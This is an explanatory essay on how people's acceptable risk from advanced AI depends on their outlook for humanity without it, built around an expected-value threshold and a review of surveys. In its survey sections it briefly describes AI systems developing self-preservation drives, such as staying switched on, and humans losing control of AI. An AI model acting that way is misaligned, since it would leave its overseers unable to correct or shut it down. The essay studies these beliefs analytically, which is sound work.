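# How attitudes to AI risk relate to beliefs about humanity's long-run prospects

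## What it means to accept AI risk, and what one can be optimistic about

People who write about the dangers of advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed humans at nearly all intellectual work, often sum up their position as the probability that such systems cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. But two people who both put it at 10 per cent can disagree completely about whether anyone should build the systems. One may find that risk intolerable, while the other thinks the world without AI is in enough trouble to justify taking it.

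People who share a fear of AI can act on it differently, as happened at the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon quit over the danger, while a colleague who agreed with him still works there. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Elon Musk has put the odds as high as 20 per cent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Both run companies that build frontier AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, alarmed by the same prospect, has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human abilities.

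### The basic terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. The wording comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, quote as defining existential risks by their threat to "humanity's long-term potential". Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. People outside philosophy disagree about whether a world in which AI rules and humans live comfortably counts. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80 per cent of 21 respondents did not regard the loss of human control by itself as doom.

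The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses this idea to consider whether mathematicians should work on AI safety. He reckons that if they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the people now alive. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people who may or may not come to exist, so on that view Gowers' figure leaves out almost all of the value at stake.

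A person's estimated risk, or p(doom) in slang, is the probability they give to advanced AI causing an existential catastrophe. Their acceptable risk is the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still go ahead. Estimated risk is a belief about the world, while acceptable risk also depends on what a person values and what they think will happen if they don't go ahead. For this reason, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) concluded in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, that no "single all-purpose number" could express acceptable risk for a society. On their analysis, people accept or reject options, and risk is only one feature of each option.

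For a decision about building AI, the relevant probability is the chance of catastrophe if we build it, but many quoted figures also factor in the chance that nobody does. Two people who report the same p(doom) may therefore disagree about how dangerous it is to build AI. Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over the main decisions, that its goals then conflict with human flourishing, and, if they don't, that it goes wrong later and cannot correct itself. If all four are 50 per cent, p(doom) is 19 per cent. If AI is certain to arrive and the other three are 30, 30 and 50 per cent, p(doom) is almost the same, at 20 per cent. But the risk given that AI arrives is 37.5 per cent in the first case, nearly twice the figure in the second.

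### Four kinds of optimism

"Optimism" is an even looser word. In technology circles it sometimes means the belief that progress will be fast. Häggström (2024), in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink*, instead uses it for beliefs about whether the consequences of progress will be good, as does the rest of this discussion. Even in this sense, it covers at least four beliefs, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

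A person can expect AI to go well, which means they estimate the risk to be low. They can expect humanity to survive without AI, escaping nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the other dangers of the coming centuries. They can expect life without AI to be good, with rising incomes and slow progress against disease, for example. And they can expect a future with successful AI to be very good, perhaps better than anything in human experience, while thinking that success is unlikely. Someone who holds both of these last views might seem like a utopian or a doomsayer, depending on which one they are discussing.

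A person's "outlook without AI" is how well they expect humanity to fare if advanced AI never comes or comes only after a long delay. It depends on how likely they think humanity is to survive without AI and how good they expect life to be if it does. Different beliefs can produce the same outlook. On a scale where extinction is worth 0, someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity survives to enjoy a future worth 80 has an expected value of 40, as does someone who is sure humanity will survive but expects a future worth only 40.

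### The threshold

Let G be the value of a future in which AI succeeds, B the value of one in which it ends in catastrophe, and W the expected value of the future without it. If the probability of catastrophe is p, going ahead is worth (1 − p)G + pB on average, and refraining is worth W. Provided that G is larger than B, going ahead has the higher expected value when

p < (G − W) / (G − B).

The right-hand side is the acceptable risk for someone who decides by expected value. The formula is a useful baseline because it shows how each belief affects that risk, though many people doubt that anyone should make such a large decision this way.

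If B is 0 and G is 100, a person who puts W, the value of the future without AI, at 80 should accept a risk of up to 20 per cent. A person who puts it at 40 should accept up to 60 per cent. This explains the disagreement in the opening example. If both people estimate the risk at 10 per cent, but one puts W at 80 and the other at 95, the first should accept up to 20 per cent and the second only up to 5. So the first goes ahead and the second refuses, although they agree about AI in every respect.

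Much of the argument by analogy in this debate is about W. Axios observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 per cent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. But a passenger who stays at home loses only a trip, so for them W is very close to G and the acceptable risk is tiny. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. Both options are risky, since people will go on dying and other threats will remain if nobody builds superintelligence. Each analogy assumes a value of W, so neither proves anything about AI. A reader who finds one persuasive has probably accepted its assumption without noticing.

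Health economists have used the same algebra for decades in a method called the standard gamble. For *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index*, researchers asked patients to imagine living permanently in a given state of ill health and being offered a treatment that would either restore full health or kill them immediately. The patients gave the highest risk of death they would accept. If full health counts as 1 and death as 0, someone who accepts a risk of up to 20 per cent values the state at 0.8. People should accept a larger risk to escape a worse state. *Measuring Aversion to Health Risks* points out that answers to a standard gamble also reflect the respondent's attitude to risk. The same caution applies to AI, where a low acceptable risk may come from a high opinion of the future without AI or from a dislike of gambling.

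### Two pessimists who disagree

Under the formula, pessimism about AI counts against building it because the estimated risk is high, while pessimism about everything else counts in favour because a low W raises the acceptable risk. A contributor to the online discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* concludes that people who worry more about other existential risks may reasonably want to leave AI alone or even speed it up.

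Many people are pessimistic about both AI and humanity's prospects without it. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 50 per cent and W at 40 would build it, because going ahead is worth 50 to them and refraining is worth 40. Someone more optimistic, who puts the risk at 5 per cent, a tenth as high, and W at 97, would refuse, because going ahead is worth 95 to them and refraining is worth 97.

There is some reason to think that the two kinds of pessimism go together. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen asks whether researchers will ever find "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple procedures with which a small group could do catastrophic damage. In his experience, the people who worry about superintelligence are also the ones who instinctively expect such recipes to be found. This is one person's impression of his acquaintances, and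 Nielsen also believes that superintelligence would hasten the discovery of the recipes, which weakens the case for using AI to escape them. But if the pattern is general, a gloomy temperament raises both people's estimate of the risk and the level of risk they would accept, and we can't tell in advance which effect is larger.

The acceptable risk also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. Extinction is a natural zero, but some outcomes could be worse, such as a permanent future full of suffering. If B is −100, the acceptable risks in the earlier example fall by half, from 20 to 10 per cent and from 60 to 30. If the catastrophe preserves something of value, the acceptable risks rise. One respondent to *Quick polls on AGI doom* would refuse to develop AI only at a risk of 80 per cent or more, partly because they thought an AI in control would probably still cure ageing and end poverty,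 and that its settling the universe would have some value. If B is 30 and W is 40, the formula gives 86 per cent, so the respondent's answer is less strange than it looks, though it depends heavily on a charitable view of what the word "catastrophe" covers.

### When a better future raises the acceptable risk

A more wonderful future with AI justifies a larger risk only if humanity cannot reach the same future later by another route. Whether the risk worth taking rises with G therefore depends on what happens to W as G grows. The table compares two cases, with B at 0 in both.

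| Value of success (G) | Acceptable risk if the future without AI is worth 80 | Acceptable risk if waiting keeps a 90 per cent chance of G |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99.2% | 10% |

In the middle column the choice is now or never, so a large enough G justifies almost any risk. In the right-hand column W is 0.9G, so the acceptable risk is (G − 0.9G)/G, or 10 per cent, however large G is. Someone who expects a wonderful future therefore has as much reason to protect the chance of reaching it as to hurry. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, may be reasoning this way, since Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

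The case for waiting depends on how good a chance of success it preserves. Three things reduce that chance: background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe from other causes, which adds up during the wait; transition risk, the one-off danger of AI's arrival, which humanity still has to face at the end; and the possibility that a pause never ends. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan describes a scenario in which a laboratory that goes at full speed runs a 75 per cent risk of irreversibly losing control of its AI. If it first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development, the risk falls to 8 per cent. With those numbers, and leaving other dangers aside, waiting keeps a 92 per cent chance of success, and nobody who decides by expected value should accept a risk above 8 per cent to go at once. The inputs are the judgements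 of a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the central quantity, which is how much protection a month of safety research provides.

Comparing AI now with AI never gives a very different answer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* supposes that the background risk never falls below some fixed level. Humanity then dies out sooner or later if it never builds superintelligence, and any chance of success, however small, is better than that. Yet the same model favours waiting as long as safety improves quickly enough. If the transition risk shrinks by a tenth each year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, another year's delay is worth its cost until the transition risk has come down to about 1 per cent. Someone could therefore accept an enormous risk rather than give up AI for good, and hardly any risk rather than wait. (For individuals the wait has a further cost, because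 some of them will die during it; Bostrom's calculations for people now alive reach thresholds as high as 97 per cent when the alternative is never.)

### Whose choice it is

This reasoning treats humanity as a single decision-maker. A company deciding whether to stop faces a different W, because its rivals may carry on. Suppose a rival is certain to build AI if the company doesn't, with a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the company believes it could build AI first with a 25 per cent risk. Going ahead is then better for any G larger than B. The value of a world without AI doesn't affect the choice, because the company can't bring that world about. Its founder might therefore go ahead while thinking that humanity as a whole should accept a risk of no more than 1 per cent.

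According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a proof that, when the damage from a catastrophe is large enough, a leading developer competing with a rival may even deploy AI at an expected loss to itself to stop the rival from winning. Both would suffer the damage whoever deployed first, so it does not affect how winning compares with losing. Building AI is therefore weak evidence that the builder finds the risk acceptable. Häggström adds that pessimism about humanity's ability to agree not to build dangerous AI can be self-fulfilling, since people who expect others to race have less reason to hold back.

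### What a survey should find

If people reason roughly as the formula describes, those with a bleaker outlook without AI should be more willing to go ahead than others who estimate the same risk. Among people with the same outlook, willingness should fall as estimated risk rises. High hopes for a future with AI should increase willingness mainly among people who think the chance will not come again. The formula predicts no particular direction for general optimism, which psychologists measure with questions about whether things usually turn out well, because a cheerful person is likely to have both a lower estimated risk and a higher W.

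Surveys that measure only people's estimates of AI risk cannot show how much risk they would accept. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. This gap does not show which group would accept the larger risk. A high estimate also does not show that a person wants anything done. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, while 6 per cent placed AI among their two most important issues.

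A test would need to ask each respondent how large they think the risk is, how much risk they would accept, and what they expect without AI. It would also need to define catastrophe the same way throughout and state clearly whether the alternative is to delay AI or never build it. *Quick polls on AGI doom* came closer than most. It asked about both estimated and acceptable risk, and listed background risk and the chance of a permanent pause among the things to consider. The median estimate was 15 per cent, and the median for the lowest unacceptable risk was 1 per cent. But only five to seven people answered the later questions, and none of them had to put a figure on the future without AI.

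## What surveys of AI researchers and forecasters show

Several large surveys record how likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is. Two surveys of experts also record how fast they want AI to advance, which is the nearest thing to a measure of how much risk they find acceptable. None includes a question about how humanity would fare without advanced AI, although a panel of forecasters came close to answering one in 2026.

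### Hope and fear in the same answers

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, and offered most of them $50 to take part in a survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers from the 2,778 who responded, about 15 per cent of those contacted.

Nearly all respondents answered one central question. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point, and then divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Their answers therefore estimate the danger if such machines are built. The median for extremely bad outcomes was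 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent, and a tenth of respondents gave 25 per cent or more.

Most of the researchers (68.3 per cent) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48.4 per cent still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance, and 58.6 per cent of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Across the whole sample, 64 per cent gave some probability to both extremes.

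A single scale from pessimist to optimist gives the same score to a researcher who is sure that AI will make little difference and one who sees an even chance of paradise and extinction. But only the second would expect much benefit from work that improves the odds of a good outcome.

The typical researcher also seems to have lost some hope over time without becoming more afraid. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the median probability of extremely good outcomes fell from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2022 and stayed there in 2023, while the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent every time. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran it again in 2024, but in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods she still described the results as "coming soon". The published answers therefore date from 2023 or earlier, when AI was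 far less capable than it is now.

### The speed they would prefer

Grace and colleagues also asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents feel "most optimistic for humanity's future". About 35 per cent chose slower progress (5 per cent much slower), 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress (16 per cent much faster). Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so beating a rival was not a reason to choose faster progress.

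How fast people want AI to progress doesn't show how much risk they would accept. Someone may want faster progress because they think AI is safe or because they think the future looks bleak without it. Someone who wants slower progress may expect the delay to make AI safer and intend to take the risk later.

Grace and colleagues break expected outcomes down by region, sector and how much thought respondents had given to the subject, but not by how fast they wanted AI to progress. In their survey, 57.8 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5 per cent chance, but only 34.7 per cent wanted slower progress. If the people who answered the question about speed resembled the whole sample, at least 23 per cent saw that much danger and still preferred the current speed or a faster one. Some of them may have thought that slowing down would not reduce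 the danger. The anonymised responses are public, so anyone could find out how large this group is and what else its members expect.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closer to linking beliefs about danger with preferences about speed. Field asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options were never, "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", and as fast as possible. The experts also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, think others overstate the catastrophic risks, and want AGI sooner. People in the other expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as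 self-preservation, and want more caution.

The experts were especially clearly divided on whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Those who wanted AGI soon tended to agree, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, while those who would never build it averaged 1.8. This suggests that people who want AGI soon mostly think the risk is low, and they may be no more willing to accept risk than anyone else. Safety researchers were the most worried group, but most of them answered "eventually, but not soon" rather than never.

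The clusters are less clear-cut than their labels suggest. In the sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have agreed with both statements.

Field also found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that people communicating the risks should start by explaining the concepts. But people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it, so low concern may cause unfamiliarity as well as result from it. The sample also includes only about ten safety researchers,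 most of them from a fellowship programme to which Field belonged.

### Experts, the public and the people who turn up

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with proven records of accurate forecasting) and members of the public to track what they believe about AI and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, 57.5 per cent of the experts and 69.8 per cent of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 per cent of the public.

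In the next round of questions, the panel estimated the chance that, by 2050, AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median was 62 per cent for experts, 70 per cent for superforecasters and 35 per cent for the public. The groups that were most hopeful about AI overall also gave the highest chances of such an event. Whether the experts look optimistic or pessimistic therefore depends on which question is used.

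*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public in 2025. Of the public, 77 per cent expected AI to have a negative long-term effect on society, compared with 51 per cent of the practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners who take this view may stay in the field to steer it. The respondents came through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-swapping website, and most were European, so the percentages may not hold for the public at large.

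The Harvard event gives some idea of how much recruitment can affect a survey's results. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke there about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and members of the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey before and after the talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the results for the 89 people who answered both times. Before the talk, their average estimate of the risk was already 50.5 per cent, about 34 points above the 16.2 per cent average among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Afterwards it was about 6 points higher, at 56.9 per cent, and the median had risen to about 70 per cent.

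Self-selection doesn't explain that whole gap, because the Harvard question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same sentence in 2024.

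Newcomers were the easiest to persuade. Of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Newcomers' estimates may depend heavily on what they heard most recently.

### Objections to the numbers

Critics suspect that self-selection has affected the AI Impacts survey too. One reader of Grace's online summary (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued in a comment that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave the same median probability of extinction or something similar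 as the whole sample, 5 per cent.

That last point is good evidence that committed worriers did not determine the median. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the distribution, since researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9 per cent. It is weaker still as evidence about how fast researchers want AI to progress. People in industry were 61 per cent as likely to take part as researchers in general, and those who did gave slightly higher odds to extremely good outcomes than academics did, so the survey may have missed some of the people keenest on fast progress.

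The wording of a question affects the answers. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people different versions of the extinction question. The median estimate was 5 per cent among those asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It was 10 per cent among those asked how likely human inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome. The second estimate should be no higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Forecasts of timing were even more inconsistent. Researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to do every task better than humans by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116.

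The most extreme example is an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), which Grace and colleagues discuss as a possible threat to their own results. College graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would have typed 0 or 1, and would be unlikely to have typed 5. It adds that nobody has shown that the lower estimates are better. This is a reasonable defence of the median, but it doesn't justify treating anyone's 5 per cent as a precise number to compare with an acceptable risk.

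It is also unclear which catastrophes the respondents had in mind. AI Impacts concedes that it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some people wrote in about other disasters. Individuals' public estimates have the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that "doom" can mean anything from extinction to permanent disempowerment. People thinking of the milder outcomes could reasonably accept a higher risk.

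Grace and colleagues also admit that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament that rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Grace and colleagues report that the superforecasters, who do have that skill, gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent for human extinction from AI by 2100, while the AI experts gave 3 per cent. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored the participants on 38 questions whose answers had become known by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate. Their record so far therefore gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower figure.

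### How close the surveys come to the outlook without AI

The tournament also covered dangers other than AI, so it is one of the few studies here relevant to how humanity would fare without AI.

| Study | Estimated risk | Preferred speed | Outlook without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Yes | Yes, over five years | No |
| Field | Indirectly, through agreement with statements | Yes, when to build AGI | No |
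| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 tournament | Yes | No | In part: risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | Yes, for catastrophes that kill over a tenth of humanity | No | In part: forecasts for slow AI progress |
| Loakman and Lin | No, only whether AI's effect on society is good or bad | No | No |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Yes | No | No |

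In May and June 2026, the panel forecast the risk of catastrophe under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans. For each, members estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of AI causing such a catastrophe at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the figure for catastrophes from any cause was 15 per cent. The typical expert attributed about 30 per cent of the total risk to AI in the slow scenario and about two-thirds in the rapid one.

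Together, these medians imply a risk of roughly 5 per cent from other causes in either scenario, since 2 per cent is 30 per cent of a total of about 7. This is only a rough estimate, because individual experts' answers may not combine in the same way as the medians. Spread over the rest of the century, the risk is less than 0.1 per cent a year, and the chance of outright extinction from those causes should be lower still. If the figure is about right, the experts see a modest background risk and don't expect rapid AI to reduce it much, which would weaken the argument that humanity needs AI to protect it from other dangers. However, some panellists thought AI was so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. For them, a separate figure for other causes means little.

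Even if progress is slow, advanced AI could still arrive after 2030. Combining the risk estimates for the two scenarios into one would also require the probability of each scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, gave rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that panellists had forecast what percentage of the panel would later pick each scenario as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23 per cent of the others to call it rapid.

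The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that a panel surveyed in June and July 2026 expected large gains in life expectancy but little change in life satisfaction. The median expert expected life expectancy in the United States, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 with slow AI progress and 95 with rapid progress. Most groups expected average life satisfaction around the world, now 5.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, to be only about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040 whatever happened with AI. Someone who values the future by length of life might therefore accept some risk for rapid progress, which would add a decade compared with slow progress. Someone who values it by life satisfaction should accept hardly any, because they would gain almost nothing, at least by 2040.

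## What studies of the public show

Psychologists have come closer than pollsters to testing whether people's expectations for humanity affect the risks they will tolerate. The most direct test so far is *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026), which compared Americans' beliefs about the end of the world with their responses to global dangers, including AI.

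### Beliefs about the end of the world

Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet and colleagues suspected that other details mattered too, because some doomsday movements have started revolutions while others have waited passively (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). They first used six pilot studies of 2,079 students and members of the public in Canada and the United States to build a 25-item questionnaire. It covers five beliefs: how soon the end will come, how far humans will cause it, how far God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much control the respondent personally has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), these beliefs were distinct from general pessimism, fatalism and fear of death.

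Billet and colleagues preregistered the main study, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. In mid-2025 they surveyed 1,409 American adults: Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Each respondent read about one randomly chosen category of risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). They then rated how severe the risk was, how willing they were to tolerate its harmful effects, and how far they would support extreme action against it. The three extreme actions were devoting 10 per cent of US GDP to the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order (Felton, 2026, *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*).

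In the whole sample, 28.9 per cent of people agreed that the world would end within their lifetime. People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and supported extreme action more strongly. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw the risks as more severe. Those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme action. People who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk. According to StudyFinds, so did those who felt they had a personal stake in how events unfold.

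StudyFinds reports that beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in perceived severity and 16 per cent of the variation in risk tolerance. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4, which is fairly strong for a survey of attitudes. The beliefs still predicted people's responses after Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

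These results provide less evidence about AI in particular because they combine all five categories. Only about 280 people judged technological risks, a category that included disinformation as well as AI. The margin of error on a correlation in a group that size is about ±0.12, so the study could detect a correlation of 0.4 but could easily miss one of 0.1.

Interpreting the finding about risk tolerance also requires knowing what people meant by "the end of the world". In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet said that some people mean human extinction and others mean a transformation of civilisation, sometimes into a utopia. In his view, people who expect a utopia afterwards, and who believe their own actions matter, can tolerate threats that distress others. In the threshold formula, these people put a high value on B, the outcome that others call a catastrophe, which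 raises the acceptable risk. Some of them may not be expecting an existential catastrophe. The finding may therefore not apply to people who think that AI could kill everyone and that this would be terrible.

The study's closest measure of a bleak outlook without AI is the belief that the end is near. The formula predicts that people with a bleak outlook will accept more AI risk than others who estimate the same danger, yet people who thought the end was near wanted more done about the risks in the study. This doesn't refute the prediction. Someone who expects the world to end soon may expect it to end from the risk they are asked about, in which case they also think that risk is high. Respondents also had nothing to gain by tolerating a debt crisis or a pandemic, whereas people who accept the risk from AI usually hope for a benefit.

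The researchers were puzzled that people who saw the end as good tolerated more risk but also gave more support to extreme action, since they would seem to have the least reason to prevent the end. Part of the explanation may be that the actions in the study included overthrowing the social order, which might appeal to someone who hopes for a new world whether or not it reduced the risk. The study is correlational, so it cannot show whether beliefs about the end of the world affect people's tolerance of risk or some deeper trait produces both.

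### How likely extinction must be to come first

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked for probabilities, which Billet and colleagues did not. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports their five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, carried out between 2022 and 2024. Three of the studies included a question about whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good or bad. Between 66 and 70 per cent of respondents thought it would be bad, between 7 and 9 per cent thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither.

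In the first American study, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century, from any cause, was 5 per cent. The researchers also asked how high the chance would have to be before preventing extinction became the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30 per cent. In China the two medians were 15 and 40 per cent. The Chinese estimates of the danger were if anything higher than the American ones, although Coleman and colleagues had expected them to be lower, partly because earlier research had found collectivist societies more optimistic about the future.

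The 30 per cent figure is the probability of extinction at which people would put preventing it ahead of healthcare, poverty and every other public problem. It does not measure how much risk they would accept. A person could give that answer and still refuse to let anyone build a machine with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, because refusing may be a much smaller sacrifice than reordering all of society's priorities.

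People's answers were also inconsistent. In the first American study, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. Yet 71 per cent said the probability of extinction would have to be higher than their own estimate for it to deserve that priority, so at least a third of the sample gave both answers. When Coleman and colleagues asked another group to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead only of transport and car crashes.

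Two experiments suggest that these probabilities have little influence on people's priorities. In the first, with 1,000 participants, one group began by saying how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This made the much greater scale of extinction more obvious, and the group's median required probability for extinction was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. But when dividing limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as education, the two groups had almost identical preferences. In the second experiment, some participants took a 10-to-15-minute course in expected value reasoning. Their median estimate of the risk was lower than the control group's (5 per cent against 12), but their required probability and priorities were about the same.

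The poll of American voters that Jain reported shows the same pattern for AI. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their two most important issues. Among everyone who thought extinction likely, only about 7 per cent made AI a top issue, compared with 6 per cent of all voters. If people's stated probabilities are so weakly related to their priorities, the level of risk they say they would accept may also be a poor guide to the policies they would support.

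### When people hear that the future will be wonderful

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether the prospect of a splendid future changes how people think about extinction. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares three outcomes. In their version, the outcomes are no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most people in each group ranked them in that order, from best to worst (83 per cent of the British control group, 88 per cent of the American one and 66 per cent of the Oxford students). Parfit expected most people to see the biggest difference between the first two outcomes, because that difference accounts for most of the deaths. He saw the biggest difference between the last two, because only extinction destroys the whole of humanity's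 future. Schubert and colleagues describe people who agree with Parfit as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Different groups saw different versions of the comparison. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only people who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
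| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile and kills nobody | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survivors reach a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

In the last version, humanity lives for a very long time without war, crime or depression, though if 80 per cent have died it first goes through a recovery period. This version both reminds readers of the long term and describes it as excellent. The reminder alone produced about half of the increase, which suggests that many people had not thought about the long term at all. People who had chosen reducing existential risk as their most important cause mostly found extinction uniquely bad even without the reminder. This was true of 86 per cent of the 28 who read the version without further information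 and ranked the outcomes as expected.

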